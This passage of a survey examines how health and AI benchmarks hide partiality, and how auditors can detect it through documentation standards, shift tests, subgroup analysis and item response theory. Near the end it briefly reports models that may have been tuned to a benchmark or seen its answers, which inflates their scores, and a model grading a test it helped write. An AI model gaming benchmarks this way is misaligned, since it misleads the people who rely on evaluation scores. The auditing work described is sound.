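| HealthBench | simulated conversations | 3,692 | 1.9% | 59.4% | 58.5% |
| Google Fitbit, sleep | wearable devices | 1,521 | 28.2% | 100% | 100% |
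| Google Fitbit, fitness | wearable devices | 1,750 | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| All six | – | 18,707 | 4.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% |

The totals don't describe any of the six benchmarks well, because HealthBench supplies every non-English query and all but nine of the conversations. Conversations make up 41% of the cases in HealthBench and almost none in the other five.

Rajkomar and colleagues identify four gaps:

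- Age and region: 6.4% of the queries concerned children and 4.6% concerned older adults. Malaria came up in 39 queries and tuberculosis in 25.
- Long-term and preventive care: managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of queries and prevention for 2.7%, compared with 39% and 23% of visits to US doctors' offices.
- Medical documents: 5.2% of queries included laboratory results, and 0.6% included text copied from a medical record.
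- Crises: suicidal thoughts came up in 73 queries and self-harm in 36. Of the 73, 62 were forum posts and only 9 came from the newer benchmarks, the group that includes conversations.

The comparison with doctors' offices may exaggerate the second gap, because people ask chatbots questions they wouldn't book an appointment for, such as what a medical term means. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved checking symptoms or managing a condition. Symptom checks and chronic care together make up about 30% of the benchmark queries. Although the categories don't match exactly, personal medical questions are not scarce in the benchmarks compared with chatbot use.

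A test needs enough dangerous cases, however rare they are in life, so the share of queries is the wrong measure for crises. If a model answered all nine of the suicide queries in the newer benchmarks safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28% (the upper 95% limit, since $0.72^9\approx 0.05$). If it answered all 73 safely, the limit would be about 4%.

A failure on such queries would barely change the overall score. High-risk queries are 4.6% of the total, so if a model's accuracy on them fell from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy would fall by less than two points. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that these benchmarks provide no basis for finding out how models perform on the missing kinds of query, but they do not claim that models do worse on them.

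### How far to trust the labels

"Adult" often meant only that a query gave no age. The category's full name is "adult (age unspecified)", and 38% of the queries asked about health in general, not about a particular person. Someone who types "symptoms of shingles" may be 30 or 80. The 89.0% figure therefore shows that the benchmarks seldom test whether a model takes a patient's age into account, but not that they leave out older people's questions.

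In another respect, the 4.6% figure overstates how well older adults are represented. Of the 861 queries in that group, 659 come from the wearable sets, where the team split each case study into three prompts about sleep or five about fitness. Those 659 prompts describe only 189 people. Outside the wearable sets, older adults account for 202 of 15,436 queries, or 1.3%.

To check the labels, the team had Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, label the HealthBench queries with the same instructions. The two models agreed 90.0% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

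$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The average kappa was 0.77, which is good, but it varied. On whether a query was too vague to answer without a follow-up question, the models agreed 92.8% of the time with a kappa of only 0.17. Both gave nearly every query the same label, so they would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance.

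Two physicians also reviewed 80 queries and judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable. They saw each label before judging it, which is an easier test than choosing one independently, and they checked only risk, topic and purpose. Neither their review nor the comparison between the two models measures how many mentions of suicide both models missed. The figures for language and conversation are reliable because the two models' labels matched almost perfectly, but the counts of rare topics are less reliable.

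### People and places

General knowledge benchmarks have a similar skew. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) used Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to look up the people and places mentioned in 20 question-answering datasets. They found imbalances by gender, religion and location across a wide range of the datasets. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, several of the datasets have too many questions about men and Western places.

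Whether this imbalance makes a benchmark partial depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure. Many of these datasets draw on Wikipedia, so a fair sample of its biographies would inherit whatever imbalance Wikipedia has. That sample would suitably test how well a model reproduces Wikipedia, but it would be a partial test of knowledge about the world. Kraft and colleagues counted what the questions mention but did not measure how the imbalance affects any model's score. Branford and Kraft cite a separate experiment in which averaging over unevenly represented subjects hid models' weaknesses on the rarer ones.

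Medical images come disproportionately from rich countries. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *State of Abdominal CT Datasets*, reviewed 46 public collections of abdominal CT scans, detailed X-ray images of the organs in the belly. They traced 75.3% of the data to North America and Europe. One doctor rated the 19 collections with at least 100 cases and judged 57% of them to have a high risk of selection bias, meaning too narrow a range of cases. It is unclear how far another doctor would have agreed.

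### What makers disclose

The makers disclosed little of this. Kraft and colleagues also read the papers that introduced 30 popular question-answering benchmarks. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only, yet just 12 of the papers stated the language. Half of the papers gave a criterion for choosing the people who wrote or labelled the questions, though sometimes the only criterion was that they were colleagues. One paper reported steps to represent different social groups.

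The largest survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers 445 benchmarks for language models. For the survey, 29 experts reviewed papers from six leading conferences. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

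The survey also covered how benchmark makers chose their test questions, which matters more for partiality. Some 17.1% of the benchmarks used at least some random sampling from a defined set of possible questions. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to obtain, and 27.0% did so in part. Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a kappa-like scale), so all these percentages are approximate.

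In an earlier survey, *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) examined fewer benchmarks in more depth. They scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria and found that most did not report statistical significance and were hard to replicate. Their documentation criteria include a discussion of limitations and a description of how the data were collected, alongside a software licence, a quick-start guide and comments in the code. Each criterion is worth up to 15 points, and the researchers treat an average of 10 as reasonably good. A benchmark could reach that average on documentation without discussing its limitations, by getting full marks on two thirds of the criteria and none on the rest.

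Developers of medical AI models describe their training patients less often than their test patients. In *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, Chen, Geevarghese and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 AI models for eye disease that researchers had tested on new patients in 37 studies. The models included IDx-DR, the first AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration approved to make a diagnosis on its own.

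| Characteristic reported | Training data (27 models) | Tests on new patients (37 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 7 (26%) | 29 (78%) |
| Gender | 7 (26%) | 28 (76%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 2 (7%) | 9 (24%) |

For most of these models, a clinician could learn the age of the test patients but not whether the training patients were similar. The review covers research up to January 2022. Reporting may have improved since, but the 2026 review of AI systems in clinical use had to drop two thirds of its studies because they lacked details of patients or performance.

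### How accurate documentation can hide partiality

Better reporting would fill many of these gaps, but a description can be complete by ordinary standards and still mislead. Suppose a dataset's makers report that 20% of its 10,000 patients have severe disease. That figure is correct if 15% of the 8,000 training patients and 40% of the 2,000 test patients are severe cases, since $1{,}200+800=2{,}000$. But no figure for the whole dataset can reveal a difference between the training and test sets. This problem is documented in ChestX-ray14, where other researchers had to tabulate the two sets in the official split to see how different they were. Nobody has counted how many benchmarks describe only the whole dataset.

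Descriptions may also cover the wrong characteristics. Age and sex are easy to extract from hospital records, while severity often requires a doctor's judgement, so makers have a reason to report age and sex but leave out severity. In ChestX-ray14, the training and test patients match closely on age and sex but differ on every finding. That is one documented case. The idea that makers generally favour age and sex is an inference, and Chen and colleagues' review of 27 eye-disease models gives it little support. Ten of the models came with a breakdown of the training images, for example by how advanced the disease was, seven came with age and gender, and many came with neither.

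Counting images or questions instead of people makes a dataset look more informative than it is. The wearable sets show this clearly, with 3,271 prompts from 857 case studies. If each case study supplies $m$ prompts, and a model's errors on prompts from the same case have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five prompts per case and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,750 fitness prompts are worth about 583. The count can also distort percentages, as it did for older adults. Both effects follow from arithmetic, and the case counts are on record for the wearable sets and for ChestX-ray14. The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption.

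A list of the patients in a dataset also doesn't show how they were selected. Suppose two teams each publish a test set of 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without, matched for age, sex and severity. One team took patients in the order they arrived, while the other kept only those whose diagnosis two radiologists agreed on. The second set is easier, so models will tend to score higher on it, even though every published count is the same. It is well documented that some datasets omit their selection rules, including those for the test patients in the Kermany X-rays and ChestX-ray14. The MIMIC-CXR team, by contrast, disclosed how it chose its test patients.

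Details can also be lost when data and results are reused. Danaei and colleagues found that 59.1% of the cases in the 46 CT collections they reviewed were reused from other collections. One of the 46, CT-ORG, takes about 94% of its cases from LiTS, a set of liver cancer patients, and LiTS took about a tenth of its own from an older set. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore be testing on the same patients without knowing it. The review did not compare each collection's documentation with that of its sources, so the claim that descriptions are lost in reuse is mostly inference.

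A survey of benchmarks provides a clearer example of detail lost in retelling. According to *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the survey by Bean and colleagues, around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining" them. In the paper, 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition, but experts disagree about nearly half of those definitions. The press release came from the researchers' own institution and reached readers who may never open the paper. Far more detail is lost when an advertisement quotes a benchmark score.

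Finally, a benchmark's makers may not know that it is partial. When Rajkomar and colleagues first labelled the wearable prompts for medical conditions, their software marked all 1,750 fitness prompts as concerning obesity. They noticed the error while checking and dropped the field. Otherwise, they would have published a false description in good faith. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler case involving AIME, a US mathematics competition. Its questions are meant for people without calculators, so they use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark maker who reuses them may state the source correctly without realising that the questions barely test how a model handles awkward numbers. In the Kermany data, the difference between training and test images went undocumented for years, but it is unclear whether the makers knew of it.

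### What clinicians want to know

A benchmark's makers can't describe everything, so it helps to know what users need. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of the clinicians wanted to be able to compare the patient in front of them with the patients who had trained the model. They asked for four things about the training data:

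- where the data came from, and why and how somebody collected them
- how many patients fell into each class, such as each stage of a disease
- which patients the developers had included and excluded
- how many patients there were

One clinician looked at an example where all the training patients had stage N1 cancer, which has spread to a few nearby lymph nodes, and asked whether the model would still suit a patient at stage N2. Knowing the training patients' age and sex would not have answered that question. Another clinician wanted to know whether a model excluded pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30, since doctors can overlook such limits in daily practice.

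The clinicians also found AUROC hard to use. One pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for a particular decision. Several participants preferred measures such as false positives and false negatives, which doctors already know from their training.

Using a tool on patients it was not designed for can do harm. Mingels and colleagues cite the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in people who have finished curative treatment. When people used it to help choose a first treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations.

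The interviews were about documenting models. Anyone documenting a benchmark that supplies both training and test data would need to answer the same four questions for each set. The interviewees were also few and came from specialist centres, and people who agree to such interviews are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Even so, several said that doctors would have little time to read about a model.

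### Forms and checklists

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting this information. The best known, "Datasheets for Datasets", published by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021, is a questionnaire about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and what people should not use it for. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. It includes the comparison missing from ChestX-ray14, between the patients used to develop a model and those used to test it. Under the international STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets, makers should describe which groups are present and which are missing, and users should check how well a model works for groups at risk of harm.

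The more recent *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes BenchmarkCards, which have two halves. The makers of a benchmark fill in one half with facts about the test, such as who wrote the questions and whether each question contains all the information needed to answer it. A hospital fills in the other half by marking whether each fact also holds in its own setting.

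Raman and colleagues use the example of a trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. Given a complete description written by doctors, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. They identified it 83% of the time from single messages written by patients, and 64% of the time in conversations. When people used the models and made the final decision themselves, they identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. By this reckoning, a more realistic benchmark could have revealed 31 points of the 61-point drop. The other 30 depended on what people did with the answers, which only a study of real users can measure. Raman and colleagues note that changing the order of the steps would change how much each one contributes to the drop.

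Raman and colleagues' completed card lists five assumptions, of which four fail in real use and one holds only partly. But they filled it in after the trial had shown the problem, so the example doesn't show that a card would have warned anyone beforehand. They say they have not validated the cards.

Evidence for the other forms is also thin. Mingels and colleagues showed participants three of them, and nobody found any one sufficient. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts, a summary modelled on drug labels, but it omitted the size and balance of the training data. TRIPOD+AI included both, though some participants found it too technical. Participants liked the Model Card least. Developers write this short summary mainly for other developers. Everybody saw the forms in the same order, which may have affected their opinions, and those opinions don't show whether the forms improve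 decisions.

Researchers could easily run a direct test of whether documentation forms help hospital buyers. They could give each buyer two benchmark reports, one from a test set that matches the hospital's patients and one from a set that doesn't, and attach completed forms for only half of the buyers. If the forms work, buyers who receive them should choose the matching report more often than those who don't.

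### A benchmark that lists its own biases

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is an example of extensive disclosure. Its 500 cases test whether a language model gives patients the right advice at each stage of a conversation. The model can ask for more information or recommend self-care, a doctor's visit or urgent care. One table in the documentation lists five sources of bias, what to report about each, and how each limits the conclusions. A second table lists the conclusions that each type of result can support. For instance, an overall score is not evidence that a model is safe for patients or that it ranks reliably above a close competitor.

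Their documentation avoids several of the problems described above. It gives both the number of cases and the number of conversation stages, and it breaks down the correct answers for each side of the split. Asking for more information is the right response in 27% of the development stages and 28% of the test stages, so on this point the two sides match. Hua and colleagues also explain that they chose cases by quota, to get enough of each kind from each source, and that the result is not a representative sample of patients. (Their counts of cases by type of care add up to 498 instead of 500, a slip that readers can find only because the counts are public.)

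The breakdowns can reveal problems that an average would hide. When given a brief instruction to be safe and direct, none of the 11 models recommended urgent care at any stage where a patient in the "child" age group needed it. Only 11 test stages involved such children, and few of those can have been urgent, so this result may come from one unusual case. A hospital that treats children can still use it to decide what to test next.

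Age is unknown for 165 of the benchmark's 500 cases, and only 18 involve older adults. The main age table combines all the cases, so it can't show whether the test cases differ in age from the rest. The data also don't include ethnicity, income or disability, and Hua and colleagues state that the benchmark can't support claims about fairness between demographic groups.

The documentation discloses that GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, drafted, reviewed and revised the cases and later classified the models' answers. This could have biased the results. Human reviewers agreed with its classifications of OpenAI's answers no more often than with its classifications of other companies' answers, which is reassuring about the grading. Nobody tested whether GPT-5.5 gained from helping to write the cases. It came eighth of 11 with the brief instruction, so any gain was too small to put it near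 the top.

### What a form cannot record

The strongest objection to forms is that they record only what their designers thought to check. The six questions on the worked BenchmarkCard cover who wrote the examples, the format of the conversation and the outcome. None covers how old or how ill the patients are, or how the makers selected them. The makers of ChestX-ray14 could have answered every question truthfully without revealing that their test patients differed from their training patients.

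AI experts told Mingels and colleagues that developers often complete the limitations sections of documentation forms "too vaguely", and that a developer without clinical training can't easily judge which biases matter. The experts suggested that developers and clinicians write these sections together. This would help with faults a clinician would recognise, such as a missing stage of a disease, but not with differences between image files that no doctor would notice.

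A standard list of questions can still make people check things they would otherwise ignore, and software can do some of the checking. Rajkomar and colleagues released the tools that produced their query profiles, so the makers of other health benchmarks can measure their contents instead of describing them from memory. But the same objection applies to these tools, because their 16 fields do not include sex or ethnicity, so a survey based on them can't detect an imbalance in either.

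Makers also have a reason to leave answers blank, since admitting a weakness may put users off. Danaei and colleagues tried to account for this in their ratings of CT collections by counting two missing answers as one high risk. But a maker who knows of a serious bias would still get a better rating by leaving the answer blank, because a blank counts half as much as an admitted problem. Counting each blank as a high risk would remove that advantage, but would also penalise makers who don't know the answer.

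Releasing details of individual cases protects users better than any documentation form does, because other people can then look for problems the makers never considered. ChestX-ray14 came with no warning about its test patients, but it included a patient number with every scan, which let other researchers find the imbalance.

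## How to test a benchmark's data for hidden partiality

The checks an outside auditor can run depend on what a benchmark's makers release. Some need only a table of patients' ages and diagnoses, while others need the images themselves or every model's answer to every question.

### Recorded variables

The simplest check is to compare each recorded variable between the training and test patients, or between a subset and the collection it came from. *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design* (Shahid and Iqbal, July 2026) reports a check of a subset of 15,000 examinations from ReXGradient-160K, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. To save computing, Shahid and Iqbal took the examinations from the first two parts of the download instead of sampling at random.

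The selected patients were younger than those in the full collection. In the test set, the standardised mean difference for age was −0.254, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If ages vary as much as they do in ChestX-ray14, this difference is about four years. The mix of men and women was almost the same.

This figure compares the selected test patients with all the official test patients, not with the training patients. The selected training patients were younger than all the official training patients by almost as much (−0.239). So if the official training and test patients match in age, the selected ones nearly match too, and a model's score is a reasonable estimate for patients of that age. The score becomes partial when someone quotes it as an estimate for the whole collection.

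The check needs only a table with one row per case, but it can't cover variables missing from the table. Shahid and Iqbal had no usable data on the hospital, the X-ray machine's maker or the patient's ethnicity. Comparing one variable at a time can also miss differences in how variables combine. If half the patients in both sets smoke and half are over 65, both variables match. But if the smokers are mostly under 65 in the training set and mostly over 65 in the test set, the model has seen few older smokers. A partition classifier that uses the variables together could detect this.

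### Attributes that give away the label

A partition classifier misses any fault that the training and test cases share. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for such faults within a single dataset. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) treats an attribute as a likely shortcut if it predicts the label and a model can infer it from the data. The auditor supplies the cases, their labels and a list of attributes, such as age, hospital or image size.

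Utility measures how well an attribute $A$ predicts the label $Y$. It is the mutual information between them,

$$\text{utility}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Drenkow and colleagues adjust it for chance and rescale it, so that 0 means the attribute says nothing about the label and 1 means it gives the label away. Low values can still matter. Take a dataset where half the lesions are malignant, and a pen mark appears on 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones. The utility of the mark is only about 0.05, but a program that looked for nothing else would be right 63% of the time.

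To measure detectability, the auditor trains a model to predict the attribute from the image or text, tests it by cross-validation, and calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. If the disease affects how the image looks and older patients have more cancers, a model could guess a patient's age by recognising the cancer. The auditor therefore trains separate models on the malignant and the benign images, so that the diagnosis can't help predict age. When the label is instead a consequence of the data, as when patients' illnesses lead to death, separating the cases by label would create misleading associations. Among patients who died, for example, those without injuries are more likely to have been seriously ill, even if injury and illness are unrelated in patients generally.

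Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on 25,331 training images from the 2019 skin lesion challenge, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

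The year and the image dimensions are the most likely shortcuts, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The models could still predict an image's original height even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit. The same could be true of the Kermany X-rays.

The zero utility for skin colour means that skin colour doesn't predict malignancy in this dataset. Utility doesn't measure whether the dataset has enough patients of each skin colour, or whether a model works equally well for all of them.

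One task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients in 5,201 extracts from medical records. For two of the three kinds of language studied, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. Another task was to predict death from intensive care records. Many of the most detectable attributes in those records were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which may reflect how busy the staff were more than how ill the patient was.

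To show how much a given utility could lower a model's performance, the team added an artificial mark to the data, trained models on it, and tested them with the mark's relationship to the label reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the skin images' dimensions, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and few clinics would have data in which the relationship is completely reversed.

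G-AUDIT can't distinguish a shortcut from useful evidence. Ventilator use, for example, is highly detectable in the intensive care data but is also a real sign of severe illness, so a clinician has to review the attributes G-AUDIT lists. The method also covers only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would have found the chest drain problem automatically, but ChestX-ray14 has no column for drains, so somebody would have had to think of drains and label them first.

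### Ordinary patients in unusual proportions

Many hospitals' safeguards check one patient at a time and raise a warning if that patient's image looks unlike anything in the training data. These checks miss changes in the proportions of different groups of patients. If 10% of the training patients were over 80 and 40% of the test patients are, no individual 85-year-old's image looks unusual.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) used handwritten digits to show that an outlier detector can miss when new data covers only part of the training data. A common detector was set to accept 95% of ordinary digits. When the training data contained no fives, it flagged 80% of the fives in the new data, with an AUROC of 0.96. When the training data contained all ten digits and the new data contained only fives, it flagged 4% of them, no more than its usual false-alarm rate, with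 an AUROC of 0.44. Each five was a normal digit, so the detector could not detect that the other nine digits were missing.

A test that compares whole sets of images can detect hidden partiality. In the version that worked best, the auditor takes two sets, such as a benchmark's training and test images, and trains a partition classifier on part of each to tell them apart. The classifier then scores the remaining images, and the auditor calculates the difference between the two sets' average scores. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor shuffles the scored images between the sets many times and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sets come from different populations. Where patients have several scans each, as in ChestX-ray14, the shuffling should keep each patient's scans together,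 or repeated scans will count as independent evidence.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, measured how often this test detects a change. They compared retinal photographs from the full mix of patients screened for diabetic eye disease with photographs from one subgroup. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate disease-grading model, which was 86.8% over all patients.

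| New images come only from | Detected with 10 images | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Grading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality photographs | 16% | 73% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Women | 7% | 28% | 58% | 78% | 98% | 87.9% |

The test needs neither diagnoses nor a list of attributes. It detected the change in the mix of male and female patients, although human experts can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs. The sample sizes in the table exclude the images used to train the classifier, which came from a set of 78,126. With only 1% of that set available, the test still detected the lower-quality photographs 72% of the time in samples of 100 images.

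Another method compares the diagnostic model's answers on the two sets. It is convenient when the auditor has few images from the new population, because it needs none of them for training. But it can only detect changes that alter the model's answers, so it missed the change in sex. Neither method identifies what changed, so someone still has to look at the images.

### Failures inside an average

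A benchmark's labels are usually coarse. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers large and small tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. A model may do well on most of these subgroups and badly on one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) named this problem hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding the subgroups.

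One way to test for hidden partiality is to list the subgroups in advance and label them. A radiologist did this for an X-ray dataset of hip fractures on which a model had an AUROC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which doctors most need help with. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the model would still have found about 93% of the total if it had missed every subtle one.

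Another way is to look for something a model's mistakes have in common. The team found the chest drain problem in ChestX-ray14 this way, when a radiologist reviewed a published network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains, which gave the AUROCs mentioned earlier, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Such labels need checking too, since the team found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax scans, while Pedersen and colleagues found them in 63%. By the earlier calculation, the network's overall AUROC of 0.87 fits the lower figure better.

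The third way is to search for subgroups automatically. The team grouped test images by the features the network had computed for them and looked for groups with unusually many errors. For pneumothorax, 17% of the scans in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On a dataset of bone X-rays, the same procedure failed to separate the subgroups that the radiologist had already identified, so an auditor who finds nothing this way can't conclude that the data has no hidden subgroups.

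Some variation in accuracy between subgroups is always due to chance. On a set of everyday photographs, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared accuracy on real subgroups, such as dolphins among the sea mammals, with accuracy on random groups of the same size. The variance between the random groups was 66% lower on average, so most of the variation between the real subgroups was not due to chance.

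An average can also conceal a failure when models move to a new hospital. Models that are more accurate in one setting are usually more accurate in another, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the pattern often results from averaging over very different cases. According to an MIT article by Jarvis, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team trained thousands of models on data from one setting, then searched data from another for cases that the best of these models got wrong. The model with the best average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. For instance, chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest.

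The lower figure is less surprising than it seems. If two models are each right about 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the slightly better one will be wrong where the other is right on about 16% of patients. That makes it "the worst model" for those patients, even though no shortcut is involved. The stronger evidence is that the failures followed a pattern across thousands of models and affected recognisable groups of patients. An auditor with ten models could easily find such a subset by chance, and should check it on other models before trusting it.

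### Faulty questions

When many models have taken the same test, an auditor can study their answers to each question separately. A total score can't show which questions are faulty. Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on three. A model that answers everything correctly scores 97. So does a model that repeats the three errors in the key and gets three other questions wrong, although only 94 of its answers are right.

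Results on single questions contain more information. In *Position*, which calls for the release of such results, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly success on each question correlates with success on the rest of the test. They used 66 models' answers to 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. For one question the correlation was 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones very well. For others it was near zero or even negative, which means that models that did better on the rest of the test tended to do worse on that question. Questions with near-zero or negative correlations may have a wrong answer in the key or ambiguous wording.

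Patterns across many questions can show that a test measures the wrong thing. One test of simple deduction has puzzles such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 of these puzzles by which models tended to solve them, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. Most puzzles with the answer "wolf" were in one group, and most with the answer "mouse" were in another. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name.

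In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) developed a more exact search for wrong answer keys. They first estimated the ability of 114 models from questions that behaved normally. For every question, they then compared two curves, one in which the strongest models nearly always agree with the key and one in which they never do. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Another language model, GPT-5.4, combined the opinions of several strong models and judged that 95% of the 200 questions that the second curve fitted best had a wrong key. The 95% therefore partly measures agreement between models. If the strongest models all make the same mistake on a hard question, the method will flag a correct key.

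On the flagged questions, one model built to rate other models' answers agreed with the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark, and either would have raised its total score.

The MIT team's search for cases that the best models get wrong closely resembles this method. A mislabeled chest X-ray would show the same pattern as one where a shortcut fails, so a radiologist should check a sample before anyone attributes the errors to the models.

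### Questions that favour one group

A question can also be sound for one group and unfair to another. Differential item functioning means that equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of getting a question right. Psychologists developed the idea for school and aptitude tests. In the usual model, a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

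$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong from weak. The question functions differently if $b$ or $a$ depends on the group.

The auditor sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band, because the groups' overall success rates can differ even when a question is fair. Suppose that 90% of strong test-takers and 40% of weak ones get a question right, whatever their group. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are strong, the groups' success rates are 80% and 50%, even though equally strong test-takers do equally well in both.

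The groups can also be languages, with the same models answering in each. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, on average, 31.8% of MMLU questions functioned differently in other languages than in English. In Swahili, 69% did. The average for MGSM, a set of school math problems, was 48.3%. Among the questions with a significant difference, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points. A translated benchmark may therefore be a different test from the original, even if every translation is accurate.

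A difference of this kind doesn't prove that a question is unfair. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) studied 42,180 questions from US school tests. It found that many of the words associated with such differences belonged to minor topics that the designers had included on purpose, so removing the questions would have narrowed what the tests covered.

### AI models as test-takers

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) described comparisons between families of AI models as still at an early stage. Methods designed for schoolchildren need several changes to work for AI models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran into most of the difficulties in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

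The auditor has to match models on the ability that each request tests. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on their total HarmBench score, 13 of 398 requests were flagged as favouring one company's models. But HarmBench mixes plain requests, requests hidden in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and a model can be good at refusing one kind and poor at another. Two models with the same total may therefore differ on every copyright request. When the team matched models separately on each kind, only one of the 13 requests was still flagged. This suggests that most of the flags arose because the total combines different skills. The result isn't conclusive, because matching on the copyright requests alone would also hide a real advantage that one company had on all of them.

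There are also fewer models than pupils, and the models are much more alike. The comparison included 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one company share training data and methods. If the 21 OpenAI models' results on a given question had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they would give about as much information as two independent models. To deal with this similarity, Land and Bikel left out models whose right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more with another model's.

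The most serious gap is that differential item functioning can reveal an advantage on some questions but not one spread evenly over the whole test. If a company's models had seen every answer in advance, they would do better on all the questions and appear more able in the analysis.

### How many patients an audit needs

All these methods can miss a real problem when there are too few cases. If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ patients, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly

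$$p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points with 100 patients and ±2.5 with 1,000. The margin is wider for the difference between two subgroups, at about ±11 points with 100 patients in each. An auditor needs about 290 patients in each subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%, and about 1,090 in each for a drop from 80% to 75%.

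Clinical test sets rarely have that many. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) audited nine models that estimated COVID-19 severity from chest X-rays. The test set had 814 patients, of whom 33 were 85 or older and 31 were Asian. The team had to leave out Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders because there were only five in total.

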